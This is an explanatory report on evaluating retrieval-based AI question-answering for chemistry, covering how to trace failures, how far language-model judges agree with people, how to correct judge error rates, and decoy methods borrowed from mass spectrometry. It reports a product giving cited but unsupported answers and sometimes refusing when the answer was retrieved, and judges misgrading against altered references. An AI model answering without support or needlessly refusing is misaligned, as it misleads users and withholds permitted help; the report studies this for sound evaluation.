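To trace a failure, the researchers checked whether the retrieved text contained the answer. If it didn't, they attributed the failure to the search; otherwise, they attributed it to the model, unless the judges had misgraded the model's response. According to the methods section, a third of the failures of CustomGPT.ai's product in pilot runs were refusals even though the search had retrieved the answer. In a later section, the researchers describe the same third as refusals or wrong answers, so the share of refusals may be smaller.

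The main experiment recorded only whether the search returned any sources, which is a weaker check. CustomGPT.ai's product abstained 289 times on questions that the documents could answer, and in 258 of those cases the search had returned nothing. When it gave a wrong answer to such a question, it cited sources 98% of the time. It seems to abstain when the search returns nothing, but often to answer when the sources don't settle the question. OpenAI's system didn't provide comparable data, so the researchers couldn't trace its failures this way.

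### How far to trust a language model as judge

In the study by do Rosario and colleagues, three models graded each answer, and all three agreed 98.9% of the time. They only had to compare a short answer with the correct one, which is easier than deciding whether a passage supports a sentence.

*Support Evaluation for the TREC 2024 RAG Track* (Thakur, Pradeep and colleagues, 2025) compared GPT-4o with human judges on 6,742 pairs of sentences and cited passages. GPT-4o and the judges chose the same label (full, partial or no support) 56% of the time. GPT-4o was more lenient and chose "no support" about half as often as the judges did. Agreement rose to 72% on another set of pairs when the judges could see GPT-4o's label, but seeing it may have influenced their choices.

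Some of the disagreement came from human error. Another person who reviewed a sample of 537 pairs agreed with GPT-4o more than with the original human judges. GPT-4o also ranked the systems in much the same order as people did, so it may be good enough for choosing a system even if it often mislabels individual sentences.

A more recent test found the same pattern with GPT-5.4. *Unjamming Deferrals* (2026) describes a chatbot that answers students' questions about policies. On a scale from 0 to 2, GPT-5.4 gave the chatbot's answers an average groundedness score of 1.67 and people gave them 1.63. But agreement on individual answers was only moderate, with a kappa of 0.40 (0 is chance and 1 is perfect).

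In the invented example, 70 of the 90 answers given were supported. If a judge rejects four of those 70 and accepts four of the 20 unsupported answers, it reports the right total but mislabels eight answers.

Cheaper automatic scorers can fail badly when the type of answer changes. *Do LLM Attribution Metrics Transfer?* (Ding, Nannapaneni and De la Cruz Weinstein, 2026) tested eight of them. One that was trained to decide whether one text follows from another had an AUROC of 0.90 on short claims but 0.53, close to chance, on a set of long answers. A language model judge avoided such failures, but it wasn't always the best option and cost about 100 times as much.

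The most relevant chemistry test is in *Building and Auditing Chemical Datasets with LLMs* (2026), which reports a check of data that a language model had extracted from papers on breaking down PET plastic. In 51 cases, a language model judge and a rule-based grader disagreed and only one of them matched the human verdict. The judge matched it in 43 of those cases. This is encouraging, but it shows only that the judge was better than those particular rules. It doesn't measure how often the judge would be right about a spectrum.

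Judges can also undermine the altered-record control. Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026), in *Judging Against the Reference*, replaced the correct answers in a grading task with false ones and instructed the judges to grade against those. On science questions, GPT-4o's grading accuracy fell from 98.5% to 49.8%, often because it rejected answers that matched the false reference. GPT-5's fell only from 97.6% to 95.3%, but *Task Matters* (2025) warns that the problem may persist in stronger models. If a record is changed from 48 °C to 53 °C, a few lines of code can check an answer for 53 °C more reliably than a judge that learned the original value in training.

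An evaluator can correct a judge's average if people label a sample of the same answers. Let a be the share of supported answers that the judge accepts and b the share of unsupported answers that it accepts. Then:

true share supported = (share accepted − b) / (a − b)

For example, if the judge accepts 95% of correct answers (a), 20% of wrong answers (b) and 57.5% of all answers, the true share of correct answers is (57.5 − 20)/(95 − 20), or 50%. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recommends using these two rates to correct the score and reporting a confidence interval. A judge may have different error rates for different models' answers, so *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) advises against reusing one model's rates for another without justification. The correction adjusts the overall share but doesn't show which labels are wrong.

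Even a perfect judge of support would miss errors like SpectraQuery's, in which an answer accurately reports the wrong rows.

### Estimating false matches with decoys

Mass spectrometrists have a similar problem. A library search can return plausible matches for thousands of spectra, too many to check by hand. One solution is to also search a library of decoys, which are artificial spectra that look real but belong to no compound in the sample. Any match to a decoy is false, so spectrometrists can use the number of decoy matches to estimate how many of the ordinary matches are false.

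Random peaks would look nothing like a real molecule's fragments, so a convincing decoy is difficult to make. *Significance estimation for large scale metabolomics annotations by spectral matching* (Scheubert, Hufsky and colleagues, 2017) starts with a real spectrum and works out a tree of how the molecule broke apart. It then makes a different fragment the starting point and recalculates the masses, keeping the pieces lost at each step the same. The decoy has realistic gaps between its peaks, but the peaks are in different places.

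They estimate the false discovery rate (FDR), the share of accepted matches that are false, as:

FDR ≈ p × D / T

The false discovery rate (FDR) among library matches above a score threshold is estimated as p × D / T, where D is the number of decoy matches above the threshold, T is the number of library matches above it, and p is the share of all top library matches that would be wrong with no threshold. If 200 library matches and 10 decoy matches pass and p is 0.6, the estimated FDR is 0.6 × 10 / 200, or 3%, so about six of the 200 matches are probably false. The formula includes p because every spectrum can match a decoy, but only some spectra have a wrong top match in the library. *Discovering type I cis-AT polyketides through computational mass spectrometry and genome mining* uses the simpler D / T, which would give 5% here.

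Scheubert and colleagues used their method to set a separate threshold for each of 70 public data sets, aiming for a false discovery rate of 1%. Compared with GNPS's default settings (a cosine of at least 0.7 and six matching peaks), the number of accepted matches rose by 139% on average, with changes ranging from a 92% fall to a 5,705% rise. The default was too strict for 82% of the data sets and too lenient for 13%, so a cosine of 0.7 can be much stronger evidence in one study than in another.

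The 1% estimate is probably too low. In tests with known compounds, the estimates were close to zero even when the true error rate was nearly 5%. If a compound is missing from the library, one of its isomers may match the spectrum better than any decoy does, so estimates based on decoys undercount wrong-isomer matches, which are the hardest errors to notice.

Proteomics researchers check such estimates with a method called entrapment. *Fusion Entrapment Enables Unbiased Assessment of False Discovery Rate Control* describes how they add database entries for proteins they know are absent from the sample, such as those from another species, so that any match to one of these entries is false.

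An evaluator can test a language model in a similar way by mixing questions about unlisted compounds with ordinary ones. In the invented example, the system answered 12 of the 20 questions about unlisted compounds, or 60%. At that rate, a laboratory where 30% of questions concern unlisted compounds should expect about 18 unsupported answers per 100 questions from this cause alone. If the system gives a confidence score, the laboratory can raise the threshold for answering until the system answers few questions about unlisted compounds, then check how many correct answers it loses.

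Test compounds that are absent from the database need to be realistic. Scheubert and colleagues also tried decoys made from randomly chosen real fragments, and these gave an estimated false discovery rate near zero when the true rate was about 15%. A made-up chemical name could be just as easy for a model to reject. A harder test would remove benzophenone's record but keep those of its isomers xanthene and 9-fluorenol, so that the search still returns a plausible candidate.

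Wen, Freestone and colleagues (2025), in *Assessment of false discovery rate control in tandem mass spectrometry analysis*, found that proteomics researchers were using three methods to check error rates. One was invalid, and another could give only a minimum error rate. Counting a language model's answers about compounds that are not in the database also gives only a minimum for its errors, because the count leaves out records that the model misreads and listed compounds that the search misses.
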